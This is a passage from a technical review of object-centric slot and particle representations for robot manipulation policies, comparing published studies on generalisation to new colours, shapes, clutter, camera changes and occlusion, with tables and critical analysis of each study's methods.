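These results are encouraging, but 5 cm is generous in an arena where the cube's position varies by only 22 cm along each axis. Träuble and colleagues also chose the 50 policies because probes on their encoders did well on real photographs, so the 80% doesn't describe a typical policy.

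A probe's accuracy under a shift was the best predictor of a policy's reward after the same kind of shift. For reaching with colours new to the encoder, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.8 and 0.9. Reconstruction error on familiar images predicted success only when the colours were familiar to the encoder. Probe accuracy is useful in practice because testing a probe takes a few labelled images and about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a reaching policy.

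Disentanglement, by contrast, did not predict success once Träuble and colleagues accounted for how much information the codes contained. For reaching, it correlated weakly with reward when the colours were new only to the policy, but this correlation disappeared among encoders whose codes were equally good for predicting the scene's properties. When the colours were new to the encoder, disentanglement did not correlate with reward.

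A plausible reason is that the policies were ordinary neural networks, which can use a mixed code about as easily as a separated one. Träuble and colleagues tried to make the policies use the separation by penalising their first-layer weights, much like the penalty on $w$ above. This improved generalisation to new colours, but more disentangled codes still gave no clear advantage. The penalty also considerably lowered the training reward on the pushing task.

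### Pretrained slots and comparisons between objects

A single vector cannot confuse two objects when the arena contains only one cube. *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested slots on tasks with several objects. In four simple 2D tasks, the agent is a red disc. Depending on the task, it has to touch a blue square, push the square to a corner, find the object that has no duplicate, or find the object with a unique colour or shape. Touching a wrong object ends the trial, except in the pushing task. The study compared slot models with single vectors and image patches, using both pretrained encoders and encoders trained with the policy.

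Slots had a clear advantage only on the two comparison tasks. Policies with slots from SLATE or Slot Attention found the odd object more than 90% of the time, nearly as often as policies that received the true properties. Policies with patches found it only about 22% of the time. Almost every representation gave success rates above 80% for touching the square. SLATE and an ordinary network trained with the policy reached about 80% for pushing it, while the other slot models failed.

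A policy using a pretrained single-vector representation did worse with several objects than with one. On the touching task, it succeeded in 99.9% of trials with one object but 68.6% with three. A policy using SLATE succeeded in 99.2% of trials with three objects.

The shift tests on the comparison tasks used shapes that appeared in neither the pretraining images nor the policy's training. The table shows the success rate (%) for finding the object that has no duplicate.

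| Input to the policy | Familiar shapes | One new shape | Two new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True properties | 93.3 | 37.3 | 21.3 |
| SLATE | 95.0 | 55.7 | 44.7 |
| Slot Attention | 93.7 | 74.0 | 57.3 |
| Single vector, pretrained | 38.3 | 35.3 | 37.3 |
| Patches, pretrained | 22.3 | 19.7 | 25.7 |

Slots kept more of their performance than the true properties did, which may reflect how the two inputs encode shape rather than how well they describe the scene. The true properties include each shape as an arbitrary number, so a star's number has no useful relation to a square's. A slot model can encode a star by its visible similarity to other shapes.

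Yoon and colleagues also separated the encoder's contribution to the drop in success from the policy's. On the task of finding a unique colour or shape, SLATE's success fell from 92.7% to 66.3% when the shapes were new to the policy but familiar to the encoder, and to 52.7% when they were new to both. Most of the drop therefore occurred even when the encoder had seen the shapes. With colours new to the policy, success was nearly the same whether or not the encoder had seen them (56.7% and 59.0%).

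The part of the policy that combines the slots also mattered, evidently because slots help only if the policy can relate them to each other. Yoon and colleagues normally used a Transformer, which compares every slot with every other. When they replaced it with a simpler network, SLATE's success fell from about 98% to 23% on both comparison tasks and from 79% to 3% on pushing.

### Moving more cubes than in training

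In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) trained a simulated arm to push coloured cubes to the positions shown in a goal image. They used Deep Latent Particles (DLP), a model that describes an image with 24 small vectors called particles. Each particle has explicit numbers for position, scale, depth and transparency, which a typical slot lacks, plus four numbers for appearance. A Transformer policy compares the particles of the current and goal images from two cameras.

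With three cubes, the policy brought all of them to their goals in 91.9% of trials. A policy with a single-vector representation learned to move one cube but failed to learn with two or more.

They also trained policies with Slot Attention instead of DLP. These policies worked with one cube but had a success rate of about 0% with two. Slot Attention often put both cubes in one slot, and the policy learned to push them to the midpoint between their goals. This was sensible, since a merged slot gives the policy only one position for two cubes. DLP avoided the problem because it had many particles, each with too little room for two cubes.

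Haramati and colleagues trained a policy on three cubes, with colours drawn from a set of six, and tested its generalisation with one to six cubes.

| Cubes | All cubes at their goals | Share of cubes at their goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| 3 (training) | 83.8% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% |

Part of the decline occurs because a trial with more cubes has more ways to fail. If each of six cubes independently had the 94.2% chance of success from training, all six would reach their goals in $0.942^6 \approx 70\%$ of trials. The actual rate was 39.8%, so the policy also handled each cube less well. Still, it placed most cubes correctly, and a related policy sorted twelve cubes by colour. Policies trained on only one or two cubes got much worse with just one more cube.

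The test was easier for the encoder than for the policy, because the encoder was pretrained on images with six cubes. Only the sorting task, with twelve cubes, used more cubes than either was trained on.

### A bound on the error with extra objects

Haramati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this kind of generalisation. It concerns the Q-function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward one can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They assume that for $N$ objects with states $s_1,\dots,s_N$, the best Q-function has the form

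$$Q^*(s_1,\dots,s_N,a) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_j \alpha^*(s_i,s_j,a)\,v^*(s_j,a)}{\sum_j \alpha^*(s_i,s_j,a)}.$$

Here $v^*$ gives a value for each object, and $\alpha^*$ gives the weight of object $j$ for object $i$. The same two functions apply to any number of objects, so a fourth cube only adds terms of the same form.

Suppose a learned function $\hat Q$ has this form too. For up to $M$ objects, its error is below $\varepsilon$ and the error in its normalised attention weights is below $\delta$. Then for $M+k$ objects, with $k$ at most $M-1$,

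$$|\hat Q - Q^*| \le 3\varepsilon + \frac{3(M+k)+2}{1-\gamma}\,\delta.$$

The error grows at most linearly with the number of extra objects, but the bound is loose at the settings used in the experiments. With $M=3$, $k=2$ and $\gamma=0.98$, the factor in front of $\delta$ is $17/0.02 = 850$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $Q$ is at most 50, so an attention error of 0.01 allows an error of 8.5 in $Q$, or 17% of its range.

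For a policy trained on three cubes, the theorem covers at most five, so it doesn't apply to the test with six. It also takes the objects' states as given, so it doesn't account for errors in the particles. The average reward fell roughly linearly as cubes were added, which fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because the theorem bounds errors in $Q$, not the reward a policy earns.

### New shapes, colours and masses

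Haramati and colleagues changed the cubes' properties too, using a policy trained on red, green and blue cubes.

| Change to the three cubes | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 91.9% |
| Star-shaped objects of similar size | 90.2% |
| Twice as long in one direction | 40.3% |
| Twice as long in two directions | 2.6% |
| Colours new to the policy | 37.9% |
| Colours new to the policy and to DLP | 55.0% |
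| One tenth of the mass | 88.8% |
| 20 times the mass | 75.1% |

DLP reconstructed the stars as cubes, which did little harm because a star of that size moves much like a cube when pushed. It reconstructed long blocks as several cubes, and the policy handled those blocks poorly. Changes in mass did surprisingly little harm, probably because the policy observes the result of each push and can correct it, whereas the planner of Nazirjonov and colleagues executes 25 steps between observations.

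Colour mattered because the policy needs it to match each cube to its goal. DLP encoded an unfamiliar colour as the nearest familiar one, so brown became green and pink became purple. Two cubes could get the same code, and so could a cube and the wrong goal. Haramati and colleagues suspect that whether codes overlap depends on which colours appear together, which would explain why the policy did no worse with colours new to DLP than with colours DLP had seen.

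All these policies were trained with rewards computed from the cubes' true positions, which are available in a simulator but not on a real robot. When the reward came from comparing particles in the current and goal images, the success rate with three cubes was only 58.0%.

### Matching objects by their attributes

A newer system, described in *3D-Aware Disentangled Representation for Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Mun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), is designed to prevent such mix-ups by separating the properties within each slot. It divides each object's slot into blocks, each with its own small set of learned prototypes. In training, the blocks come to hold separate properties such as colour, shape, size and position. The encoder combines several camera views and learns to draw the scene from other viewpoints. Training isn't fully unsupervised, because it uses masks of the robot and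 the background.

Their policy pairs each object with its goal by comparing all blocks except position, then compares the paired objects block by block. The table shows the success rate, in percent, for pushing two objects to their goals. "Haramati policy" means the Transformer policy from the cube experiments.

| Test | DLP, Haramati policy | Block slots, Haramati policy | Block slots, block policy |
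|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 98.4 | 98.4 | 96.7 |
| New shape–colour combinations | 74.7 | 77.3 | 89.5 |
| New combinations, both objects the same colour | 38.8 | 68.2 | 83.7 |
| New colours | 42.2 | 58.2 | 82.8 |

On new combinations, block slots alone added less than three points, and most of the gain came from the policy that compares blocks. This may explain why Träuble and colleagues found no benefit from disentanglement, since their policies had no such mechanism. But Mun and colleagues did not combine the block policy with ordinary slots, so the comparison does not measure how much the separation itself contributes. Results for new colours varied widely between the three seeds, with standard deviations from 10 to 27 points.

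The two systems differed most when the cameras moved. With familiar objects, the DLP system fell from 98.4% to 5.9%, while the block system fell from 96.7% to 94.8%. Even a single new view lowered the DLP system to 80.2%. Mun and colleagues had pretrained the block encoder on images from random camera positions, so the viewpoints were new to the policy but not unusual for the encoder. The block system's result is still strong, because this kind of shift causes many other robot policies to fail.

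### Particle codes that shift before contact

Good reconstructions of unfamiliar objects do not guarantee a good policy. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built DLPWM, a world model that predicts how DLP particles change after each action, and trained a policy on the predicted sequences. They compared it with DreamerV3, a widely used agent that also learns from predicted sequences but represents the whole scene with one unstructured state.

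The world models DLPWM and DreamerV3 were trained on seven combinations of shape (cube, ring or L-profile) and colour (red, blue or green), then tested on the remaining two. On LPIPS, an error score designed to match human judgements of image similarity, DLPWM's reconstructions scored 0.066 on familiar combinations and 0.064 on new ones, while DreamerV3's scored 0.102 and 0.096. When the models predicted 15 steps ahead on new combinations, both scored 0.118.

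DLPWM reconstructed the new combinations well, but neither model got worse on them. The test shows that DLPWM produces sharper images in general, but it gives no evidence that particles make a world model more robust.

The policies were trained only on the standard task of lifting a cube, with no distribution shift. DLPWM's policies learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it, and they earned less reward than DreamerV3. Ferraro and colleagues found this with both networks they used to combine the particles. Each learning curve comes from only two seeds, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

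To find the cause, they examined 39 moments of contact between the arm and an object in ten trials. The object's codes for position, scale and appearance began to change up to ten frames before contact, just when a grasp requires the most precision. An untouched object should keep the same position code, so this looks like a failure of isolation caused by the approaching arm.

Ferraro and colleagues hypothesize that this drift caused the policies to fail, but their data can't confirm it. They did not correct the codes to see whether grasping improved, or check whether DreamerV3's state changes in a similar way before contact. The arm may also hide part of the cube as it approaches, which would make some change in the codes unavoidable. Errors in the predicted rewards could produce the same poor grasping.

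They propose, but did not test, giving the policy a running average of each particle's code $z_t$ in addition to the code itself:

$$m_t = \lambda\, m_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, z_t$$

Such an average removes brief flicker but is less effective against a drift that lasts ten frames. Suppose the position code suddenly moves by 1 cm and stays there. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the average has moved by $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$ cm after ten frames. With $\lambda=0.99$, it has moved by only 0.1 cm, but it would respond just as slowly if the gripper really moved the cube. The raw code would show real movement immediately, but the policy would have to learn when the code is reliable.

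Other object-based world models have supported strong policies. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) train the slots, world model and policy at the same time, as the agent interacts with the environment, without a pretrained encoder. They report better final performance than leading agents on three tasks from Yoon and colleagues' benchmark and on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks seen from the robot's own viewpoint. None of these tasks involves grasping, so the results are compatible with the idea that close contact causes DLPWM's difficulty.

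## Robot policies trained from demonstrations

Rewards based on an object's true position are hard to obtain outside a simulator, so roboticists often train policies on demonstrations instead. A person steers the arm through the task, or a motion planner does so in simulation, and the policy $\pi$ learns to predict the demonstrated action $a_t$ from the image $x_t$. With slots as input, the simplest loss is

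$$\mathcal L = \lVert \pi(S(x_t)) - a_t \rVert^2.$$

Like the rewards in the previous section, this loss doesn't stop the policy from relying on a tablecloth that never changes in training. The training data also includes none of the policy's own mistakes, so the policy isn't trained to recover from them.

### New colours and sizes in simulation

*Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) compared slots with global features on RoboShape, a set of three simulated tabletop tasks with 2,000 demonstrations each. The policy received images from one front camera and no measurement of the arm's position. Its slots came from SAVi, the video model that passes slots from frame to frame. The global features came from DINO and from R3M, a network pretrained on videos of people handling objects. All three encoders stayed frozen while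 the policy trained.

The demonstrations already varied the colours of the table, the background and the distractors (objects irrelevant to the task). The tests used new colours, and distractors that were larger or smaller than those in the demonstrations. The results table shows success rates for pushing a red cube to a target, each measured over 300 trials. It gives each loss in percentage points and as a share of the original rate.

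| Test | R3M | Loss | SAVi slots | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 0.88 | | 0.69 | |
| New distractor colours | 0.26 | 62 points (70%) | 0.55 | 14 points (20%) |
| New background colours | 0.70 | 18 points (20%) | 0.60 | 9 points (13%) |
| New distractor sizes | 0.76 | 12 points (14%) | 0.56 | 13 points (19%) |

The slot policy's performance dropped much less than R3M's when the distractors changed colour. Its advantage was smaller with new backgrounds, and with new sizes it dropped slightly more than R3M, although Chapin and colleagues describe its drops as consistently smaller. The R3M policy still performed better in absolute terms with new backgrounds and new sizes. It could recover after a failed push, whereas the slot policy tended to get stuck.

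On the second task, picking up the cube and moving it to a set position, only the slot policy ever succeeded. Its success rate was 0.56 in familiar scenes and between 0.44 and 0.51 after the shifts. R3M usually grasped the cube but released it in the wrong place. No policy managed to put the cube in a bin. The slot policy moved the cube above the bin but didn't let go, perhaps because the cube already looked like it was inside when seen from the front.

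The comparison favours slots because SAVi, unlike R3M and DINO, was trained on images from the demonstrations, which show the same cube, arm and table from the same camera position. Some of SAVi's robustness may come from this training rather than from its slots. A single-vector autoencoder trained on the same images would have been a fairer baseline. The DINO policy failed every trial even in familiar scenes, so its results give no information about robustness.

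### Slots and dense features from one backbone

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* provides a better-controlled comparison. Chapin and colleagues paired the same policy architecture with each of seven frozen encoders, two of which compress DINOv2 features into 10 slots. One of these two learned from COCO photographs and the other from robot videos. They trained each policy on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail, and then added distractors or changed the textures or lighting. The table shows average success rates over three seeds for five of the encoders.

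| Input to the policy | Distractors | Textures | Lighting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, dense features | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| DINOv2 slots, trained on COCO | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DINOv2 slots, trained on robot videos | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Theia, dense features | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-50, dense features | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The first two rows are the most informative because their policies share a backbone. Adding slots raised success by 21 points with new textures and 19 points with new lighting, but lowered it by 18 points with distractors. This fits the hypothesis that slots protect a policy against changes in appearance, but also shows that they can make it handle clutter worse.

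The means are less favourable to slots than the texture and lighting results. Theia, a network trained to imitate several vision models at once, had nearly the same mean as both slot models and did best with distractors. One of those vision models is CLIP, which learned to match images with text, and Chapin and colleagues suggest that this helps the policy ignore irrelevant patches.

The size of the advantage of slots over DINOv2 needs particular caution, because it depends heavily on how the policy receives the backbone's features. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier report of this work, with identical MetaWorld shift scores for every shared encoder except DINOv2, which scored only 0.11 with distractors, 0.03 with new textures and 0.39 with new lighting. The earlier report used a global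 DINOv2 feature and the later paper used dense features, each on the grounds that its choice consistently outperformed the other. Slots still beat the stronger baseline in the later paper, but their apparent advantage under new textures was 21 points, down from 45 in the earlier report.

The shared backbone also does not isolate the effect of grouping by object, because the slot model passes on far fewer vectors, carries information between frames, and has a module that received additional training on COCO. The study has no control like the k-means compression of Kapl and colleagues to separate these effects.

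### Results on real arms

In the real-robot experiments, Chapin and colleagues used a Franka robot arm and four tasks, such as stacking bowls in a pan and putting plates in a dish rack. Each task had 50 demonstrations. They ran 12 trials per task and condition, or 48 for each policy and shift. They tested distractors and new textures, but not new lighting.

| Input to the policy | Distractors | Textures | Mean |
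|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, dense features | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Theia, dense features | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, dense features | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| DINOv2 slots, trained on COCO | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| DINOv2 slots, trained on robot videos | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The gap between 0.41 and 0.07 is about six standard errors if the trials are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In familiar scenes, ResNet-50 performed about as well as the best slot model, which succeeded in 56% of trials. After the shifts, ResNet-50 lost most of its success, while the slot model lost about a quarter. The best policy still failed in more than half of the shifted trials, and four tasks are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

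Training the slots on robot videos helped only when the videos were varied. In familiar scenes on the real arm, three slot models, each trained on one of three robot datasets, scored 0.45, 0.38 and 0.26, while the model trained on COCO photographs scored 0.48. A model trained on all three robot datasets scored 0.56. After the shifts, it scored 13 points higher than the COCO model, a difference of about two standard errors.

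The earlier report used a different robot, the low-cost SO-100 arm, with five tasks and 10 trials for each, so its results can count as a separate, smaller experiment. The report's best slot model, VideoSAUR trained on robot videos, succeeded in 72% of familiar trials, 58% with new lighting, 50% with new textures and 24% with distractors. Theia scored 32% both in familiar scenes and with distractors. DINOv2 scored 22% in familiar scenes and almost zero under every shift. As in MetaWorld, slots helped most when appearance changed and least in clutter.

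### Slot merging and the number of slots

To find out why distractors hurt performance so much, Chapin and colleagues examined the slot masks at several levels of clutter in MetaWorld. The slots for the background and the arm changed little, but features of the distractors leaked into the slots for the target object or the gripper, because Slot Attention has to assign every patch to some slot. In an example from the earlier report, the slot that should have held only a hammer also covered a brown box.

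Suppose the cube and a box share a slot. The cube covers ten patches 20 cm from the arm's base, and the box covers ten patches at 40 cm. If the patch values encode position, the slot's average is 30 cm, where the table may be empty. A policy that has learned to reach for the slot's position will close the gripper there and miss both objects.

More slots should reduce merging. The starting slots are random draws from one distribution, so an experimenter can change their number without retraining the encoder. Chapin and colleagues took the slot model trained with 10 slots on robot videos, extracted between 4 and 20 slots, and trained a new policy for each number.

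- **4 slots:** success with distractors fell to 0.34.
- **10 slots:** success was 0.76 in familiar scenes and 0.46 with distractors.
- **20 slots:** success was about 0.61 in familiar scenes and 0.60 with distractors.

With 20 slots, the distractors did almost no further harm, but the policy was worse to begin with. Let $q$ be the share of scenes that contain distractors. The two settings have equal average success when

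$$0.76(1-q) + 0.46q = 0.61(1-q) + 0.60q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.52$. By these figures, 20 slots are the better choice only if more than half of the scenes are cluttered. The estimate is rough, because the score with 10 slots and distractors had a standard deviation of 0.14 across seeds, as large as the gain itself. However, success with distractors rose and then levelled off near 0.60 as the number of slots grew, which makes a lucky result less likely.

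Chapin and colleagues attribute the loss in familiar scenes to over-segmentation, which leaves the policy to learn which of many vectors matter. This is plausible, but the best result in familiar scenes also came with the number of slots used to train the encoder. Training a separate encoder with 20 slots would show whether the loss occurs because the policy has more slots to process or because the encoder is run with a number of slots it wasn't trained with.

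Slots can miss a small object even without added clutter. On a MetaWorld task where the robot puts a small object on a shelf, the slot model trained on COCO succeeded in 20% of familiar trials and Theia in 55%. On an assembly task with a larger object, the slot model succeeded in 90% and Theia in 36%. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the slot model failed to segment the small object.

### Adapting the number of slots to the image

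Ideally, a model would use few slots for a bare table and more for a crowded one. One approach starts with a fixed number of slots and merges similar ones afterwards. This can rejoin an object that the model has split across slots, but *QASA* (2026) points out that it cannot handle more objects than the original number of slots. Another approach starts with more slots than any scene should need and keeps only some. AdaSlot learns which slots to keep, with a penalty that controls how many it selects on average. QASA keeps the slots that score best on a measure of quality.

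*MetaSlot* (2025) removes duplicates and then groups the image again:

1. Slot Attention groups the patches as usual.
2. The model matches each slot to the nearest entry in a learned list of prototypes.
3. Where several slots match the same prototype, the model removes the duplicates.
4. The remaining slots compete for the patches again, with some noise added to the patch features during training.

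The second grouping matters because a removed slot may have held half of the cube, and those patches must be assigned to another slot. But two identical red cubes could also match the same prototype, in which case the model might remove the slot for one of them.

*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler method. It trains the slot model normally, then discards any slot whose average attention is close to zero. This adds no parameters and shortens the input to later stages, but it can't separate two objects that share a slot or rejoin an object split across two slots.

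None of these papers tests a robot policy in clutter. An adaptive slot count could in principle combine 0.76 in familiar scenes with 0.60 among distractors, but the policy might fail when the number of slots changes. If every demonstration produced five slots and a cluttered table produced twelve, the policy would receive an input unlike any it was trained on. Chapin and colleagues avoided this by using the same number of slots in training and testing.

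*STORM* instead addresses how the policy can tell the slots apart. It ties slots to the nouns in the task instruction, always adding "robot arm", and attaches information from each slot's mask to give the policy the object's location. While the policy trains, the slots continue to learn from their own visual losses, but errors in the predicted actions cannot change the backbone. For an instruction such as "put the red cup on the tray", the policy would have a slot tied to the cup's description even if the table held ten other things.

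### Selecting slots in videos without action labels

Another way to deal with surplus slots is to find out which ones carry information about the robot's actions. Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues, in *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, do this for videos that show behaviour but don't record the actions. They build on LAPO, a method that invents its own action code $z_t$. One network infers the code from two consecutive frames, and another uses it to predict the second frame:

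$$z_t = f(x_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal L = \lVert g(x_t, z_t) - x_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

If only the robot moves, $z_t$ has to describe its movement. If a film is playing behind the robot, the film changes far more pixels than the robot does, so $z_t$ may describe the film instead.

Klepach and colleagues divide the video into slots with VideoSAUR. They train a linear probe on each slot, using a few recordings with known actions, and keep the slots that best predict those actions. They then run LAPO either on these slots or on images that show only the regions the slots cover. They train a policy to predict LAPO's action codes, then train it further on at most 2.5% of the recordings, with the true actions, so that it can control the robot.

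The tests used four MetaWorld tasks and four simulated bodies that run, hop or walk. In the table, a score of 1 equals that of a policy trained with true actions for every recording.

| Test | LAPO, clean video | LAPO, distracting video | With slots | With masked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, moving background | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Moving bodies, moving background | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
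| Moving bodies, also changing camera and colours | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

On MetaWorld, slots recovered $(0.48-0.31)/(0.65-0.31) = 50\%$ of the loss caused by the background, and the share was similar on the moving bodies. Masked images worked as well as slots when only the background changed, but worse when the camera and colours changed too. Removing the background leaves any change in the robot's own colour in the image. Klepach and colleagues attribute the slots' advantage under these combined changes to their DINOv2 features, so that advantage may come more from pretraining than from grouping.

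The distractions were present in the training videos, so the experiment shows that slots help a policy learn from messy data, not that they keep it reliable when the data change. The results do contrast with the slot-count trade-off in Chapin and colleagues' experiments. On a basketball task, using slots beat plain LAPO with every number of slots from 2 to 15. Many of the extra slots were near-copies (only seven of 15 were distinct), and the probe selected the one or two that mattered. Passing only selected slots to the policy may therefore avoid the penalty for having too many, although nobody has tested this with new distractors.

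VideoSAUR also frequently put the arm and the objects it handled into a single slot, even when there were more slots than objects. Klepach and colleagues suspect that the recordings were too uniform for the model to learn to separate things that move together. If so, slot merging has a second cause, which adding slots won't fix. Merging did little harm in this method, which mainly needs to detect movement, but it could do more harm in a policy that has to estimate the distance between gripper and cube.

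### New placements and hidden cubes

In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated arm to pick up a red cube and carry it to a target. The policy learned from 1,000 demonstrations with random cube and target positions. They tested it on new positions drawn from the same random process and kept the scene's appearance the same, so the experiment measures in-distribution generalisation to new placements, not robustness to a distribution shift.

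The slots came from SPOT, which adds Slot Attention to a frozen DINO backbone and, like the COCO model above, was trained on photographs. It produced seven slots for each of two cameras. The alternatives used the same backbone without slots.

| Input to the policy | Vectors from both cameras | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Global features | 2 | 32.6% |
| Reduced set of patches | 32 | 31.7% |
| All patches | 392 | 1.0% |
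| Slots | 14 | 55.0% |

The 1.0% is not a fair measure of dense features, because the policy was changed to accommodate them. With 392 vectors per time step, it no longer fitted in the graphics card's memory, so Li and colleagues cut its input from five frames to one and its output from ten actions to one. They acknowledge this and don't attribute the collapse to the number of vectors. The reduced set kept only 16 vectors per camera, which could easily lose detail about a small cube. The study gives good evidence that slots beat a global feature, but it doesn't fairly compare slots with full dense features.

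Each of the main figures comes from 900 trials of one selected version of the policy, so the variation between training runs is unknown. All four policies also received the target's position in the camera images, calculated from the simulator's true coordinates. Without this information, the slot policy succeeded 31.0% of the time. Adding it raised the success rate by 24 percentage points, slightly more than the 22 points gained from slots. Better camera calibration and sharper images raised the slot policy's success rate to 68.7%, close to the 71.7% it reached with the true 3D position.

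Li and colleagues also sorted the failures automatically, using the arm's motion and the gripper's state. Near misses, in which the arm came within 10 cm of the target but did not finish, fell from 31% of trials without a target position to 2.5% with the 3D position. Failures to grasp the cube did not decrease, with 15 in 200 trials without a target position and 24 with the 3D position, so better information about the goal evidently can't make up for a poor view of the cube.

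This weakness was much worse when the arm had to stack the red cube on a green one. Success was 5.3%, and in 144 of 200 trials the arm never grasped the red cube. Li and colleagues blame occlusion, because the approaching arm hides the cube from one camera and SPOT, which processes each frame separately, has no memory of the cube. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not try a slot model with memory or a policy without slots on this task. Giving the policy a longer history may not help, since an early version of the cube-picking policy succeeded 6.7% of the time whether it received 5, 20 or 40 frames.

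### Giving each slot a memory

Embodied-SlotSSM, from Chung, Hanyu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation*, stores the history in the slots instead. It passes slots from frame to frame and trains them with a contrastive loss, much as SlotContrast does, but it also maintains a memory $h^k_t$ for each slot $k$:

$$h^k_t = A(s^k_t)\,h^k_{t-1} + B(s^k_t)\,s^k_t.$$

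The matrices $A$ and $B$ depend on the slot's current content, so the model can learn when to keep old information. If the cube disappears behind the arm, an $A$ close to the identity and a $B$ close to zero would preserve the stored information about it. The model also keeps separate memories for the cube and the gripper, which works only as long as the slots don't swap objects.

Chung and colleagues tested the model on LIBERO-Mem, ten simulated tasks in which the current image isn't enough to choose the right action. One task is to lift a bowl and put it back exactly three times. The new model completed 14.8% of the subgoals on average, compared with 5.0% for both π0 and SlotVLA, a slot-based policy that received eight frames. In the two tasks that hide an object inside a basket, it completed 30% and 20%, while the other policies completed none.

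The tested version received the correct current subgoal as text, such as "bowl 1 on plate 3", so these figures don't show that the memory works. A monitor with access to the simulator's state tracked progress, which is much of what the memory was supposed to do. Even with that help, the model completed no subgoals in five of the ten tasks.

Results on ordinary LIBERO tasks support using history more clearly. SlotVLA succeeded in 32.0% of trials with one frame and 75.5% with eight. Embodied-SlotSSM reached 83.0% using a quarter as many vectors, again with subgoals supplied. This differs from Li and colleagues' result with longer windows, perhaps because their early policy lacked information that more history could not provide. Chung and colleagues did not change lighting, textures or backgrounds, so their results do not show whether a slot's memory would survive such a shift or carry an early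 error through the whole task.

### Finding objects by a fixed address

A large policy network has to find the relevant slot before it can use the slot's contents. Ordinary attention finds it by comparing a query with a key computed from the whole slot, including the object's position and current appearance. Moving the camera changes the key, so the network may select the wrong object. *LIBERO-Plus* analyzed failures and found that existing policies often misjudged the target's location after a camera change.

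Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OA-WAM*, separate the two functions. Their model gives each object an address $a_k$ that stays fixed for the whole trial, and a state $h_{k,t}$ that changes with every observation. The address combines a verbal description, the object's appearance in the first frame and a randomly assigned code that distinguishes identical objects. Leaving out a scaling factor, the attention weights and the result are

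$$w_k = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot\kappa(a_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot\kappa(a_j)}}, \qquad r = \sum_k w_k\, v(h_{k,t}),$$

where $\kappa$ computes the key and $v$ the value. The key depends on the address, while the value contains the current state.

Suppose the red cup scores 2 and a blue cup scores 0, so the red cup gets a weight of 0.88. With ordinary keys, a new viewpoint might change the scores to 0.5 and 1, and the red cup's weight would fall to 0.38. With fixed addresses, the keys stay the same after the first frame. This makes the right choice more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the query $q$ can still change.

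In this system, a vision-language model names the objects and SAM 3, a large segmentation model, outlines and tracks them, so the slots don't come from unsupervised learning. The policy is a world action model, which predicts future observations as well as actions. Liu and colleagues trained it on standard LIBERO demonstrations and tested it on LIBERO-Plus without further training. The table gives success rates for three versions, averaged over three training seeds.

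| Version | Standard LIBERO | Moved camera | Mean of camera, robot start and layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slots | 97.4% | 76.0% | 79.7% |
| Slots, ordinary attention | 97.4% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| Slots, fixed addresses | 99.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |

Slots alone brought no improvement under these geometric changes, even though a powerful segmentation model had found the objects. The gain of about 11 points came from changing how the network selects objects. This shows that a policy can use objects badly even when it receives them well separated. The result doesn't contradict those of Chapin and colleagues, who tested changes in appearance and clutter with a much smaller policy.

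The benefit also held when both slot versions had identified the target correctly at the start, so it doesn't come from better initial detection. With only the external camera, fixed addresses raised the mean from 78.8% to 82.3%, about a third of the gain they gave when a wrist camera was also used.

OA-WAM succeeded in 90.5% of trials across all LIBERO-Plus variants, compared with 84.5% for π0.5. Other methods can be comparably robust without slots. *ΔWAM* (2026), a world action model that changes how training weights prediction errors, scored 96.2% with new robot starting positions, compared with 90.7% for OA-WAM, and 94.1% with new backgrounds, compared with 98.4% for OA-WAM. The two papers used different evaluation procedures, so small differences mean little.

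On real robot arms, OA-WAM completed 89 of 100 trials in unperturbed scenes, compared with 73 for the best of five other policies. OA-WAM's addresses seem particularly useful when objects look alike. When the experimenters added a lookalike cup, OA-WAM succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, while Fast-WAM, a world action model without object slots, succeeded in 9.

The model depends on assigning the addresses correctly in the first frame. When Liu and colleagues swapped two objects of the same kind at the start, success fell from 80.0% to 54.3%. The model also predicts each object's next state and searches for the objects again if the prediction is far off. This check helps when tracking fails later, raising success from 56.3% to 68.0% in trials where the experimenters swapped two tracks midway. But if the model follows the wrong object from the beginning, its predictions can still match later frames,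 so the check may not detect the mistake.

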